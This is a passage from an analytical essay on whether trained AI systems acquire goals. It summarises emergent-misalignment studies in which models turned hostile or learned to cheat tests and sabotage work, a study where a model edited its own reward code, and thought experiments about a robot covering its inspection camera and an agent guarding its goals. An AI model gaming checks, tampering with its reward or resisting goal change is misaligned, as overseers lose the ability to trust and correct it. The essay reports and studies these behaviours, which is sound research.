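Experiments with language models have since shown that the effect of training can depend very much on something other than the behaviour trained. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When they trained another copy on the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, that copy didn't become hostile.

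Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour didn't appear.

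In both studies, two models learned to produce the same kind of output and then behaved very differently elsewhere. What a model did in training is therefore a poor guide to what it learned, unless we also consider how the situation was described to it. It is harder to say whether either model acquired a new terminal goal. Either may have learned something more like a character, which affects many kinds of answer without aiming at any one result.

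### Is the reward itself the goal?

Some people argue that a machine can act only on its own check of whether it has succeeded, so its real goal in these cases must be to make that check register success. Cleaning a room or collecting a coin would just be a means to that.

Using a standard is different from wanting a particular result from it. Suppose a robot can either clean a room or cover the camera that inspects it, and a covered camera always reports a clean room. A good result is worth 10, the effort of cleaning subtracts 1, and covering the camera subtracts nothing.

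| Action | Value if it wants a clean room | Value if it wants a good report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 9 | 9 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 10 |

Both robots evaluate their options before acting. The first scores the state it expects the room to end up in, and the second scores the report it expects. They choose differently once the camera is within reach. If the camera was out of reach throughout training, the robots would have behaved identically, so training could have produced either one.

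In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't assume an agent trained by reinforcement learning will aim to get reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or represent it at all.

Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts away some rubbish. Training strengthens whatever helps the robot recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot has never pressed a button that delivers reward directly, training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. A more intelligent robot might work out what the button does. But if it has come to care about putting rubbish away, it could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead. By the earlier argument for goal preservation,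 it would then have a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner argues that training could lead a system to want reward, but that this is one possible result among others, and we would have to establish it for each system. The CoinRun experiment supports him, since the program ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward.

Later experiments show that models sometimes do act on the process that scores them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, at first by flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to do. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. The cheating model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained also got its rewards without doing the work.

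This is evidence against the view that models never pursue reward, but it is weaker evidence that they want reward for its own sake. A model that cheats on a test may want a high reward, may want the test to be recorded as passed, or may have learned that cheating is how to deal with tests. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could convince the model that failing a particular test would earn more reward than passing it. A model that wants reward should then fail on purpose, while one that wants to pass should keep cheating.

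### Selection for intelligence

Habit and training change a single agent, while selection can replace the goals in a population by removing the agents that have them. Some writers expect selection to remove narrow goals.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, but disputes that machines that compete and improve themselves will keep a goal like making paperclips. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, the essay predicts that useful means will become ends in themselves and that agents that pursue intelligence itself will win out, though it doesn't predict that these agents will be kind to us.

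The main argument is that a trivial goal is hard to keep. A paperclip maker has to work out anew what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips.

Even a small disadvantage in growth could matter if competition goes on long enough. Suppose a rival doubles its resources every period, while the paperclip maker multiplies its resources by 1.98. If they start with equal resources, the paperclip maker has 37% as much as its rival after 100 periods, and less than 1% as much after 500.

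But nobody knows whether the disadvantage is as large as 1%, or whether it persists. If instrumental goals are almost as tractable as terminal ones, as Arbital argues, a capable planner would need very little extra thought to gather resources for the sake of paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that this argument covers only how well an agent plans, not whether its goal survives reflection and competition. That is fair, but valuing intelligence for its own sake could also be a disadvantage. Selection favours intelligence only where it helps an agent spread, so an agent that spends its resources on thinking while its rivals build factories may lose to them.

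A commenter illustrated this with ants, which have been very successful because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might do better than a few very clever ones if they could reproduce easily and copy useful tricks from each other. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This seems right about ants, but it assumes a contest in which general intelligence decides the outcome.

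According to the essay, the strongest objection is that a machine with a trivial goal might need to win only once, because it could then prevent any competitor from arising. The essay answers that keeping this position would itself demand constant thought, since the machine would have to repair itself, control its copies and watch for new threats. That may be true, but a paperclip maker could do all of this thinking to protect its paperclips. Once it has no rivals, a 1% disadvantage no longer makes it lose its position.

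Human history is offered as evidence that goals also change from within. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the early universe, and a desire for status led people to develop category theory. Critics answer that the underlying goals haven't changed, and that a rocket launch is just a new way of showing off. Either way, people started with many loosely connected drives, so their history may be weak evidence about a machine that starts with one precise goal. The essay lists several findings that would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes, or self-modifying systems that protect whatever goal they inherited.

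Selection can change which goals are common without weakening the influence of any agent's goal on that agent's actions. Even if the selection argument is right about which agents win, a paperclip maker that loses still made paperclips because it wanted them. Only the claim that agents change from within implies that an agent's original goal stops guiding it.

### Is survival the only goal?

The writer Jamie Freestone reverses the idea of instrumental convergence. Bostrom treats survival as a means to whatever final goal a machine has. Freestone thinks survival, or "self-perpetuation", is the final goal, and everything else an agent seems to want is a means to it. An AI that manages someone's schedule will soon disappear unless it does so in a way that keeps it running.

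Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a signalling protein, and when enough bacteria gather, the protein becomes concentrated enough to switch on the genes that make them glow. The light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. In open water, where glowing would only attract attention, the protein drifts away and the bacteria stay dark. Freestone says it would be backwards to treat survival as a by-product of the glow, since this mechanism exists because it helped the bacteria and the squid survive and reproduce.

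He admits that his principle is tautological, because things that are bad at persisting tend not to persist. He also doubts that anything in nature has goals in the full sense, so "the only goal" is partly figurative. And he lists cases that don't fit the principle well, such as predators that eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, parasites that kill the hosts they depend on, and a machine that might destroy humanity and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations.

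The argument infers a goal from a condition for having goals. A violinist has to breathe to play, but that isn't why she plays. Likewise, an agent has to survive to pursue most goals over any length of time, but it may want survival only as a means or not want it at all. As with our taste for sugar, the origin of the bacteria's behavior is different from its present cause. Past survival explains why they glow in a crowd, but they would still do so if it became fatal tomorrow.

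We could test whether a machine aims at survival or at its nominal goal by making the two conflict. Suppose it can either make 1,000 paperclips and then be dismantled, or make ten and sit idle for ever. A machine whose only goal was survival would make ten. One whose goal was to make paperclips would make 1,000, so its goal would determine what it did even though the choice left one fewer machine of its kind.
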